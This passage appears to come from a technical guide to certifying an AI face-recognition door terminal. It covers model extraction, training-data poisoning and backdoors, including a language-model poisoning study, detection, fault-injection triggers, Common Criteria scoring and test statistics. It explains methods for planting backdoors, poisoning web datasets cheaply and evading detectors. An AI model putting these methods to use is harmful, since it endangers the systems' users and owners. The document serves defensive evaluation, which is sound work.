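A low-fidelity copy may still be useful to an attacker. Horváth and colleagues point out that errors in the recovered parameters may not weaken evasion attacks much, and that the architecture alone helps an attacker build a substitute. A terminal could meet its 70% fidelity claim and still reveal enough for someone to design glasses that fool it. The laboratory should therefore use its best copy to design glasses, whatever the copy's fidelity, and test them at the door alongside glasses designed on a public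 network. If the glasses designed on the copy work much better, the terminal has leaked information that matters for security.

Stealing the network should hardly change the verdict on the terminal's claim about adversarial glasses, because that test already assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the network. Extraction does more harm to a product that resists evasion only while its parameters stay secret.

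## Checking training-data integrity and testing for poisoning

Unlike model extraction, which requires access to a terminal, data poisoning happens before the first terminal is built. By the time a terminal reaches the laboratory, the only trace of the attack is in the network's parameters. Testers could stand in front of the terminal all week without triggering the checked-headband backdoor from the poisoning claim, because none of them would wear that headband.

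The laboratory first reviews the manufacturer's records. It then adds its own poisoned data to the training set to test how well the manufacturer's checks and training process handle it. Finally, it examines the network that ships in the device for signs of poisoning.

### What poisoning does and how to measure it

The manufacturer's own accuracy tests will usually reveal poisoning that lowers the terminal's overall accuracy, but not a backdoor or targeted poisoning, which might make one burglar's face match a particular employee's.

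*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares wrong labels with backdoors on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Wrong labels noticeably reduced accuracy. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, even with 20% of the training images poisoned.

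Checking the labels does not catch every backdoor either. A saboteur could put a yellow square on pictures of speed-limit signs and leave their correct labels unchanged. The network can then learn that a yellow square means a speed limit, and may misread a stop sign that has one. TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA with NIST as a test partner, poisoned malware detectors this way. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the test team added a trigger to harmless PDF files and kept their correct labels, so that the detectors would treat malicious files with the same trigger as harmless. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors that a saboteur can create without editing any pictures, by choosing something that already appears in some of them, such as glasses, and changing only the labels.

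A manufacturer can also inherit a backdoor from a network that someone else has trained, even if its own pictures are clean. Many companies download such a network and adapt it with their own pictures. The first published backdoors in image classifiers could survive this further training, and a later attack on general-purpose image networks carried over to models built on them for several tasks.

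The table shows the usual measures for an invented trial with 100,000 training images.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data altered | Altered images ÷ all training images | 250/100,000 = 0.25% |
| Trigger success rate | Openings ÷ attempts by strangers wearing the trigger | 270/300 = 90% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | Accuracy after clean training − accuracy after poisoned training, both without the trigger | 99.0% − 98.8% = 0.2 points |
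| Near-trigger accuracy | Correct rejections ÷ attempts by strangers wearing something similar | 291/300 = 97% |

The last measure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). To apply it to the terminal, testers could have strangers wear a striped headband instead of the checked one. If the terminal still rejects them, the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger, and a tester is unlikely to set it off by accident.

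The tester also needs to compare the trigger success rate with the rate for a network trained on unaltered pictures. If the checked headband already opens the door for strangers with that network, poisoning is not the cause. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) likewise treats a pattern that pushes a cleanly trained classifier towards the wrong answer as an ordinary weakness rather than a backdoor.

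### Evidence from the manufacturer

The laboratory asks the manufacturer for:

1. the source and delivery date of every batch of pictures
2. a hash of every file, recorded on arrival (a hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file)
3. a list of the people who could add, alter or relabel pictures, and logs of what they did
4. the labelling contracts, including who labels the pictures and who checks them
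5. the publisher, version and hash of every pre-trained component.

The same records would help the manufacturer meet the poisoning clauses of prEN 18282. The manufacturer has to extend the records whenever an update contains a retrained network.

At the manufacturer's site, the laboratory can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the records. It can also trace 100 randomly chosen pictures back to their deliveries, or try to relabel a picture from an account that should not have permission. But it cannot learn there what happened to a picture before the manufacturer recorded its first hash. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) warns that even data from a trusted source may already be poisoned. To check the supplier's staff and systems, the laboratory has to visit the supplier, so the manufacturer's contract with the supplier should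 give the laboratory the right to do so.

Matching hashes also don't prove that the manufacturer trained the network on those files. The laboratory could watch the training or have the manufacturer repeat it. Training uses random numbers, so repeating it will probably produce a slightly different network unless the manufacturer recorded and fixed those numbers.

Berghoff and colleagues, who work at the BSI, recommend checking random samples of pictures that outsiders have labelled. If a saboteur has mislabelled 1% of the pictures, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. If he has mislabelled only 250 out of 100,000, the chance falls to 53%. Finding a wrong label may not prove sabotage, because Berghoff and colleagues cite datasets in which up to 30% of the labels were wrong by accident. Checking samples also won't reveal poisoned pictures with correct labels unless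 the reviewer notices the headbands.

### How cheaply someone could poison web data

Pictures from the web are harder to trace, and poisoning them can cost very little. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, for a year.

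Three of the datasets they examined contain faces. These are older than the others, so more of their domains had expired.

| Dataset | Pictures | Share that $1,000 would buy | Downloads per month | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | At least 0.17%, about 4,400 pictures | At least 3 | None |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | At least 0.61%, about 610 | At least 7 | Yes, but most download scripts ignored them |
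| PubFig | 60,000 | At least 0.32%, about 190 | At least 15 | Yes, but most download scripts ignored them |

To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases, even though they could not change the captions. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used the attack and found none.

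After their warning, six datasets began to publish hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. The checks also reject harmless pictures, because websites often resize or compress them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A manufacturer that kept only the matching pictures would lose two-thirds of the dataset, so it has a motive to switch the check off. The laboratory should ask for the download logs to see whether the check was on and what happened to the pictures that failed.

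Pre-trained networks need a similar check. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public network, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. The laboratory can compare the manufacturer's file with the original publisher's. It should also compare the network's structure with the published design, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in an extra component. The manufacturer should be able to explain any difference.

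### Retraining with planted poison

The records show how the manufacturer protects its data. To find out what happens when that protection fails, the laboratory plants some poison itself:

1. The laboratory copies the purchased pictures, chooses a trigger and alters some of the pictures. It keeps the list of altered files secret.
2. The manufacturer runs its usual checks on the copy and records which pictures it removes.
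3. The manufacturer trains one network on what remains and another on the unaltered pictures.
4. The laboratory installs each network on a test terminal, and strangers wearing the trigger try to open the door.
5. The manufacturer deletes the poisoned pictures and network, so that neither can end up in a product.

The manufacturer's checks might remove 940 of 1,000 altered pictures, along with 3,000 clean ones. Only the trial at the door shows whether the remaining 60 are enough for the poisoning to work. The laboratory should also adapt the trigger to the manufacturer's filter. If the filter detects patches with sharp edges, for example, the laboratory should try a trigger without sharp edges.

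Under the claim, the saboteur can alter up to 1% of the pictures, or 1,000 out of 100,000. The laboratory should also test smaller numbers, because a filter that looks for unusual groups might find 1,000 people in identical headbands but miss 100. Training starts from random numbers, so results can vary and each trial needs several runs. Testing four amounts with three runs each would require training 12 poisoned networks.

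Research on language models gives a reason to measure poisoning by the number of poisoned samples instead of their percentage of the training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published an experiment on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

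They found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

Nobody appears to have shown the same for image models, and the evidence is indirect. The 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M show that a tiny share can be enough, but Carlini and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the same number of pictures in datasets of different sizes. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tests models that process both images and text, found that the amount of poisoned data mattered for some image triggers, which worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned and reliably at about 5%.

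Seddik and Seddik analyse how the trigger strength an attacker needs, meaning roughly how conspicuous the trigger must be, depends on π, the poisoned share of the training data. In a model whose internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength grows with 1/√π. In a model that learns its features, as modern networks do, it grows only with 1/π^¼. An attacker who can alter only a hundredth as many pictures therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. By this theory, an attacker who alters a fixed number of pictures would need a slightly stronger trigger as the dataset grows.

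The paper derives these formulas for a single artificial neuron and idealised data. Its experiments with small networks on three sets of small images support the general conclusion that a weaker trigger works on networks that learn features. A laboratory should not use the formulas to calculate a safe limit for a face-recognition network, but the results suggest that poison too weak to affect a simple model may still work on such a network.

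The trigger in the training pictures can differ from the one shown at the door. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) points out that an attacker can make the trigger in the training data as strong as he likes, but real surroundings limit what he can show to a device, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign. A stronger training trigger does not always help him, because the network may learn the pictures containing it so easily that they have less influence. The laboratory should therefore plant faint, normal and exaggerated versions of the headband in the training data and use the same real headband at the door each time.

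### Searching the finished network

A manufacturer could do well in this trial and still ship a poisoned network if someone had altered the original pictures in a way the laboratory did not think of. The laboratory therefore also searches for unknown triggers in the network that ships.

One method is trigger reconstruction. For each possible answer, the tester uses the network's gradients to find the smallest pattern that makes almost every image produce that answer. Suppose a road-sign camera recognizes ten signs. For nine of them, the smallest pattern covers about 100 pixels, but for "speed limit" it covers only 9, which suggests a backdoor.

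A door terminal has no fixed list of answers, so the tester has to adapt the method. He looks for a pattern that raises the similarity score of two different people above 0.6 when both wear it. He then prints the pattern and tries it at the door to see whether the claim holds.

In activation analysis, the tester runs all the training pictures labelled as one person through the network and records the outputs of one of its last layers. Genuine pictures of that person should give similar values, while pictures of strangers in headbands may form a separate group. Two groups can also form for an innocent reason, such as the person growing a beard, so someone has to look at the pictures. This method needs the training data. In another version, the tester raises the output of one neuron at a time and checks whether the network then gives the same answer for every image.

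A third option is to look for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the network. This is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models and when the tester has similar clean and backdoored networks for comparison. Trigger reconstruction needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, especially as the models grew. If the manufacturer adapted a public network, the laboratory should also obtain the original, because comparing the two makes a backdoor much easier to find.

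In each TrojAI round, NIST ran the competitors' detectors on networks they had not seen, some clean and some with a backdoor. It eventually scored them mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When the test team prepared a round using Android malware classifiers, the best existing detection method it tried scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest attack. Those classifiers were small networks that took lists of app features as input, so the scores do not predict how well backdoor detection would work on a face-recognition network. Reese and colleagues also report that methods developed for one kind of model often fail on another.

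Even a good detector produces many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 10 networks in 1,000 have a backdoor. The detector will flag 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 is real. The laboratory should examine a flagged network more closely, and fail the terminal only if it finds a trigger that works at the door.

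Such a trigger may not come from sabotage. The TrojAI teams found that networks often develop similar weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass around them. The cause doesn't change the terminal's verdict, but it does affect the repair. If the cause is poisoned data, the manufacturer should remove the data and train a new network, because Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor from an existing network as an unsolved problem.

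### Backdoors that no practical search can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Their first construction adds a digital signature check to the model. The attacker hides a valid signature in tiny changes to an image, and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer only if the signature is correct. A tester who can only submit images would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is impractical if the signature scheme is secure, though one who can read the parameters might notice the check.

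The second construction also works against testers who can see every parameter. It applies to certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. To recognise the pattern, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

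These proofs depend on unproven but widely accepted assumptions in cryptography. They also assume an attacker who can choose the network's random numbers or build in a signature check. An employee of the image supplier who alters 1% of the pictures can do neither, but a company that trains the network for the manufacturer could do both. The second proof, however, does not cover the deep image-recognition networks that such a company would normally deliver. If the manufacturer has outsourced the training, the laboratory should ask for evidence of how it was done and give little weight to a search that finds nothing.

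### A guarantee from majority voting

One defence gives a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned pictures without having to find them. The manufacturer divides its pictures into 50 separate sets and trains one network on each. When someone stands at the door, all 50 networks vote on whether to open it.

Suppose 38 networks vote to keep the door shut and 12 vote to open it. Each picture belongs to only one set, so altering it can change only one network's vote. If a saboteur altered 12 pictures, he changed at most 12 votes, and without his changes the result would still have been at least 26 to 24 for keeping the door shut. With 13 altered pictures, it could have been 25 to 25, and the outcome would depend on the tie rule. Altering up to 12 pictures therefore could not have changed the decision, whatever the tie rule.

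The guarantee holds only if altering a picture does not move it to another set. The manufacturer could, for example, assign pictures by delivery number. If it assigned them by a hash of their content, altering a picture could move it to another set, which would affect two networks and reduce the guarantee to six pictures. The 50 networks also must not share a pre-trained component, because a backdoor in that component could change all the votes.

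The main drawback is lower accuracy. With 100,000 pictures split among 50 networks, each network learns from only 2,000. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who published this method in 2020, reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 networks, whereas an ordinary network trained on all the images usually exceeds 90%. The terminal would also have to store and run 50 networks instead of one.

The guarantee is also far too small for the terminal's claim, which allows 1,000 altered pictures. Even a unanimous vote of 50 networks is guaranteed to hold against only 24. To cover 1,000, the manufacturer would need at least 2,001 networks, each trained on about 50 pictures. Voting is more realistic for simple tasks with plenty of data, where each network can learn enough from a small share.

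### Backdoors that a hardware fault sets off

All the triggers so far appear in front of the camera. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection in Embedded Neural Networks* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that respond to a disturbance of the chip instead. The researchers trained a network to give a chosen answer whenever one particular internal value was unusually high. In normal use that value stays low and the network works correctly. To set off the backdoor, the attacker changes the value by sending an electromagnetic pulse into the chip at the right moment or by briefly disturbing its power supply.

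They tested this on a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, and tried four published detectors on each backdoor.

| Images and location of the changed value | Pulses that produced the intended fault | Detectors that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, input image | 34.3% | 4 of 4 |
| Digits, first layer | 20.2% | 3 of 4 |
| Digits, second layer | 17.8% | 1 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, second layer | 5.8% | 0 of 4 |

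Whenever the fault succeeded, the network gave the attacker's answer. An attacker can keep trying, since a failed pulse usually does no harm. Hommes and colleagues had added a signal to the device's software that marked when to send the pulse, and an attacker without it would need longer to find the right moment. The detectors did worse on the deeper backdoors because most of them look for a trigger in the image, which these backdoors don't use.

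An audit of the training pictures would miss most of these backdoors. An attacker has to control the training software or edit the finished parameters to plant one inside the network, and Hommes and colleagues showed that editing works without any training data. The manufacturer's hashes should therefore cover the training software and the parameter file on its way to the factory, as well as the pictures. Hardware testers could also miss the backdoor. If they see the door open after a pulse, they may record an ordinary fault and repair the circuit, leaving the backdoor in the network.

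The laboratory can look for such a backdoor in software first. It runs the terminal's network on a computer, sets one internal value at a time to its maximum and checks whether a stranger's similarity score rises above 0.6. With 6,000 internal values and 50 faces, this takes 300,000 runs. Hommes and colleagues found that a single fault of this kind hardly affects a normal network, so a value that opens the door to many strangers when set to its maximum would stand out. The hardware testers can then try to force that value to its maximum on the chip. This search would miss a backdoor that needs two faults at once, which Hommes and colleagues did not study.

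The manufacturer can also make the faults harder to produce. One countermeasure has the chip load each value twice, disguise each copy with a different random number and compare the results. No single pulse succeeded against it in 500 attempts, but two precisely timed pulses could still defeat it. Protecting the network's multiplications in the same way would make the terminal much slower, because it replaces one instruction with ten.

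## Scoring three attacks on one device

After finding which attacks work on the door terminal, the laboratory scores each one. The terminal is being evaluated at AVA_VAN level 3, so it fails if any working attack scores 13 points or fewer. The three attacks are a printed patch that fools the face recognition, a side-channel attack that recovers the network's parameters, and a backdoor planted in the training images. The scores are illustrative, but the values follow the definitions in the Common Criteria methodology.

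### A patch designed on a public network

An intruder downloads a public face-recognition network and copies staff photographs from a company's website. He finds the employee he most resembles and uses published code to design a patch for his cheek that makes the public network mistake him for that employee. He prints the patch, tries it on a terminal he has bought, and then goes to the office.

| Factor | Points | Reason |
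|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to two weeks | 2 | He makes one patch for one face, using existing code. |
| Expertise: proficient | 3 | He knows how face recognition behaves and can follow instructions, but he invents nothing. |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | The network, the code and the photographs are all online. |
| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | He needs the office door for less than a day. |
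| Equipment: standard | 0 | He uses an ordinary computer and a consumer printer. |
| Total | 6 | Basic |

If the patch works, the terminal fails at every level. The laboratory may have spent four weeks on its own designs, but that doesn't raise the score, because it made three items for each of ten testers and the intruder needs only one patch.

The intruder may have to try several public networks before one of his patches also fools the terminal. Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose a framework for estimating the risk of these transferred attacks across a wide range of surrogate models. A laboratory that tried only one surrogate and failed to fool the terminal would therefore have weak evidence that the terminal is safe. If trying more networks takes the intruder a month instead of two weeks, the total rises only to 8.

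### Recovering the parameters from a purchased terminal

In the second attack, someone buys a terminal, opens it, records the chip's electromagnetic emissions and calculates the network's parameters from them.

| Factor | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: up to three months | 10 | He has to set up the measurements, record the traces and work through the network layer by layer. |
| Expertise: expert | 6 | He has to adapt a published method to this chip. |
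| Knowledge: restricted | 3 | He needs the network's architecture, which the manufacturer gives to installers under a non-disclosure agreement. |
| Window of opportunity: unlimited | 0 | He owns the terminal, so nobody can catch him, and he can buy more. |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | The methodology gives power-analysis tools as an example of specialised equipment. |
| Total | 23 | High |

Access to a purchased terminal fits "unlimited" better than "easy", because "easy" means less than a day of access and this attack takes three months. A laboratory that rated it "easy" would get a total of 24, which falls in the same band. If no lower-scoring attack works, such as reading the parameters through a debug port, the terminal resists a moderate attacker and can pass at level 4.

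The three-month estimate assumes a small network. At the measurement speeds researchers have reported, attacking a network with 1.7 million parameters would take almost three years, which scores 19 points for time and brings the total to 32. The table's highest time band begins at six months, so an attack that takes seven months gets the same time score as one that takes three years.

The methodology treats an attack as impossible if the secret changes before the attacker can finish, as when a key changes every week and the attack takes two. ENISA's smart-card rules are similar. If the operator deactivates a card's individual key within days of its loss, an attack that takes a week is useless, but a key shared by the whole system may justify a year's work. The terminal's network is more like the shared key, even if the manufacturer tries to improve its score by sending out a retrained version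 every two months. Each new version will probably behave much like the old one, so an old copy keeps most of its value. The laboratory can check this by measuring the old network's fidelity to the new one.

### Poisoning the training images

The poisoning score depends on who the attacker is and where the training images come from. The terminal's manufacturer buys some of these images from a supplier. The last column shows how the score would change if the manufacturer had collected those images from the open web instead.

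| Factor | Outsider, purchased images | Supplier's employee, purchased images | Outsider, images from the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | One month: 4 | One month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive: 7 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
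| Total | 24, high | 11, enhanced-basic | 8, basic |

All three saboteurs need about a month to choose a trigger, try it on a small network of their own and alter the images. They can follow published methods, so they need only be proficient, and an ordinary computer is enough.

The outsider who targets purchased images has to find out which batches the supplier is preparing for this manufacturer, which only particular teams know. He must also keep access to the supplier's systems for at least a month, until the altered batch is sent. The employee learns about the batches under the supply contract's non-disclosure agreement and can alter the images in a few hours of normal work. For images on the open web, the list of addresses is public, and anyone can buy expired addresses in a day.

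Bitton and colleagues asked experts to compare attacks, and the experts considered access to data harder to get than knowledge of it. This is consistent with the first column, where access contributes the most points. The laboratory should agree with the certification body beforehand that the window of opportunity covers access to the training data.

The attacker in the terminal's claim is an employee of the supplier, so the relevant score is 11, and the terminal fails at level 3 if the backdoor works. If the claim had specified an outsider, the same network trained on the same images could have passed at level 4. A buyer should check which attacker the security target specifies.

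Waiting time can also distort the result. The saboteur who buys expired web addresses may wait a year for the manufacturer to download the images. If the laboratory counted that year, elapsed time would score 19 and the total would rise from 8 to 23. The Common Criteria methodology counts the time an attacker needs to "sustain effort", which suggests leaving the wait out. ENISA's rules for tamper-resistant housings, however, count a third of any unattended time that the attack method requires. Those rules were meant for waits such as glue hardening. Waiting for a download requires almost nothing from the saboteur, so it should not add 15 points to the product's score.

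### When two laboratories disagree

Two competent laboratories could choose neighbouring values for the same factor. The table shows how much one such difference matters.

| Attack | Factor in dispute | One laboratory | The other | Highest level the terminal can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Expertise | Proficient, total 6 | Expert, total 9 | None in either case |
| Side channel | Equipment | Specialised, total 23 | Standard, total 19 | 4 or 3 |
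| Side channel | Expertise | Expert, total 23 | Experts in several fields, total 25 | 4 or 5 |
| Poisoning by an outsider | Window of opportunity | Difficult, total 24 | Moderate, total 18 | 4 or 3 |
| Poisoning by an employee | Knowledge | Restricted, total 11 | Sensitive, total 15 | 2 or 3 |

Of the three results, the patch's is the least sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Raising any two factors by one step brings the total to 13 at most, so the terminal still fails at level 3. Raising any three by one step brings it to at least 14, and the terminal passes.

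The result for the outsider who poisons purchased images depends on whether he needs access for slightly less or slightly more than a month. The scores for those two cases differ by 6 points, the largest single step in the table. With an intermediate access score of 7, the total would be 21 and the terminal could pass at level 4.

Only the last row changes the verdict on the terminal's actual claim. One laboratory could rate the delivery details as restricted because the supplier holds them under a non-disclosure agreement, while the other could rate them as sensitive because only one team at the supplier sees them.

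The smart-card rules don't apply to the terminal, but their definitions and examples can help check such judgements. ENISA counts information as sensitive only if, among other safeguards, it is kept on secure IT systems that an evaluator has examined. If the image supplier has no such systems, "restricted" is the better choice, and the terminal fails. For the side-channel attack, ENISA rates a low-end oscilloscope as standard equipment, but a high-end one, or a workstation for recording electromagnetic signals, as specialised. The laboratory can therefore repeat part of the attack with a low-end oscilloscope to see whether 4 points for equipment are justified.

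ENISA's document describes smart-card attacks only in outline and refers laboratories to the certification bodies for more detailed examples and ratings. Nothing comparable exists yet for attacks on trained models. According to the proposal for ISO/IEC 25959, as published by the British Standards Institution, the standard will use well-known attacks on deep learning to show how its table works.

Under ENISA's rules, the laboratory has to justify its values in its report, the developer may challenge them, and the certification body decides if the two cannot agree. A developer has no reason to challenge a score that is too high, so the certification body should check high scores especially carefully.

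### The side-channel attack under the smart-card rules

The table below shows the same attack's scores under the smart-card rules, with separate scores for identification (developing the attack) and exploitation (repeating it on another unit). The last column shows what the exploitation score would be if every terminal had a different network.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation, same network in every terminal | Exploitation, different networks |
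|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | 0 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | 0 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | 0 | Public: 0 |
| Terminals needed | Under 10: 0 | 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 15 | 0 | 12 |

If every terminal has the same network, exploitation adds no points, because the first attacker can pass on the file. The total is 15, which is too low for any rating. If the networks differ, the second attacker would have to measure his own target. He could follow the first attacker's instructions on where to place the probe and when to record, so a proficient person could finish within a month, but he would still need the equipment. The total would be 27, enough for the device to be rated as resistant to a moderate attacker.

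The manufacturer could not get those 12 points by rescaling or reordering the neurons differently in each terminal. The parameter files would differ, but the networks would all produce the same outputs, so copying one would be equivalent to copying them all.

After the same attack, the terminal can therefore still pass at level 4 under the generic table but gets no rating under the smart-card rules. The laboratory cannot fail a door terminal under rules written for cards, but the smart-card result seems more realistic for a secret that every unit shares.

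### A patch that works in 12% of attempts

Suppose the patches designed on a public network open the door in 12 of their 100 attempts, while the printed glasses and masks never open it. The claim allows at most 3 openings in 300 attempts, so 12 openings refute it, and the terminal fails because the attack scores 6.

If the claim had no limit, the laboratory could consult ENISA's guidance on attacks that disturb a smart card's chip. According to that guidance, whether one success in 10 or 100 attempts is enough may depend on how the card is used. At an office door, either rate is usually enough because an intruder only has to get in once.

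If the attempts are independent, an intruder has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.88⁵) of succeeding at least once in the five attempts allowed before the lockout. If he waits out the ten-minute lockout and tries five more times, his chance rises to 72%. In an hour he can make six rounds of five attempts, which raises it to 98%. An hour at the door still counts as easy access, so the lockout adds nothing to the score. A lockout that lasted until an administrator reset the terminal would help more, because it would limit the intruder to five attempts.

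The attempts may not be independent, however, and an average of 12% can arise in very different ways:

| How the patch behaves | Chance that a randomly chosen stranger gets in within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 12% chance, whatever happened before | 47% |
| It works 60% of the time for one person in five and never for the others | 20% |
| It always works for 12% of people and never for the others | 12% |

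The lower figures are not necessarily reassuring, because an intruder can test his patch on his own terminal beforehand. In the second case, an intruder whose patch works 60% of the time has a 99% chance of getting in within five attempts. A gang could test several members and send the one with the best results. An intruder whose patch keeps failing can also move closer or turn his head, which makes the next attempt less like the last.

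The laboratory can tell from its records which case is more likely. The test plan for the terminal divides the 100 patch attempts into 20 sessions of five. If the attempts were independent, about nine sessions would include at least one opening. If all 12 openings came from two testers, at most four sessions would, because each tester has only two patch sessions. The laboratory should therefore report the results for each tester as well as the average.

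### Using stolen parameters to open the door

Now suppose that patches designed on public networks open the door only twice in 300 attempts, which is within the limit, but patches designed on the terminal's own network open it more often than the limit allows. An intruder then needs a copy of that network to design a patch that works well enough. He could recover it through the side channel, read it through an unprotected debug port or get it from an insider.

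The laboratory scores the whole attack route from start to finish, rather than adding the side-channel attack's 23 points to the patch's 6. It adds the time for each step, but normally takes only the highest value for expertise, knowledge and equipment. ENISA's rules for tamper-resistant housings forbid scoring each step separately and adding up the totals, because factors such as expertise and tools would count more than once.

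| Factor | Side channel, then patch | Debug port, then patch | Leak by an insider, then patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three and a half months: 13 | Three weeks: 4 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 | Critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
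| Total | 27, beyond high | 8, basic | 17, moderate |

The parameters are critical information, but only the third route scores 11 points for knowledge. On the other two, the intruder works out the parameters or reads them from the device, and the scores for time, expertise and equipment already include that effort.

The result depends on the lowest-scoring route that works. If the debug port is open, the terminal fails at every level, even though neither the port nor the patch would open the door alone. If the manufacturer closes the port, the insider's leak becomes the lowest-scoring route, and the terminal can pass at level 3 but not at level 4. The side-channel route never determines the result for the door, but it matters for the separate claim that nobody can copy the network. The attacker breaks that claim as soon as he has a good copy, which takes 23 points.

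Under the smart-card rules, developing the side-channel attack and the patch would score 15 points for identification. If every later intruder needs a patch for his own face, he might spend several days (4 points), need to be proficient (2) and use standard equipment (2). The total would then be 23, which rates the device as resistant to an enhanced-basic attacker. But if one patch works on any face, a layman can print it within an hour, and exploitation scores only the 2 points for equipment. The total is then 17, which rates the device as resistant only to a basic attacker. The laboratory should therefore have its testers swap patches to see whether one person's patch works for others.

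## What a laboratory result does and does not show about the device in use

If the door terminal stays shut in all 300 attempts with printed glasses, patches and masks, the laboratory knows that its own attacks failed. The buyer, however, wants to know whether the terminal would resist any intruder of the stated strength. It follows that it would only if 300 attempts are enough and the laboratory's attacks and conditions favoured the intruder at least as much as any he could find himself.

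### How much 300 failed attempts prove

Assume that every attempt has the same unknown probability p of opening the door, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of no opening in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the upper limit p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A claim of "at most 1%" therefore needs about 300 attempts without an opening, and a claim of "at most 0.1%" needs about 3,000. At five attempts per session, the terminal's lockouts during those 3,000 attempts would alone take 100 hours.

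The terminal's claim allows three openings in 300 attempts, but three openings are weaker evidence than none because they raise the upper limit to about 2.6%. A terminal with a true rate of 2% would pass this test about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail it about 35% of the time. To show a rate of at most 1% despite three openings, the laboratory would need about 775 attempts. If all three openings came from the 50 attempts with glasses at 200 lux, the upper limit for that combination is about 15%.

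These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, but the 300 attempts come from only ten people. If a pair of glasses either always works for its wearer or never does, the laboratory has in effect run only ten trials. With no success among ten people, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, so the glasses could still work for about one stranger in four. Thirty testers with ten attempts each would give a tighter limit from the same number of attempts, but the laboratory would have to design and print items for 20 more people.

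Tests on vehicles usually have far fewer runs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars from best-selling US brands with printed patterns that hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the camera. They drove past each pattern three times. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a true rate as low as 37%.

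Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because the camera has several chances to detect the sign on each approach. That is plausible, but all of those chances came with the same print and the same afternoon light. They say they stopped at three runs because thirty per pattern would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely.

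### Attacks and conditions outside the sample

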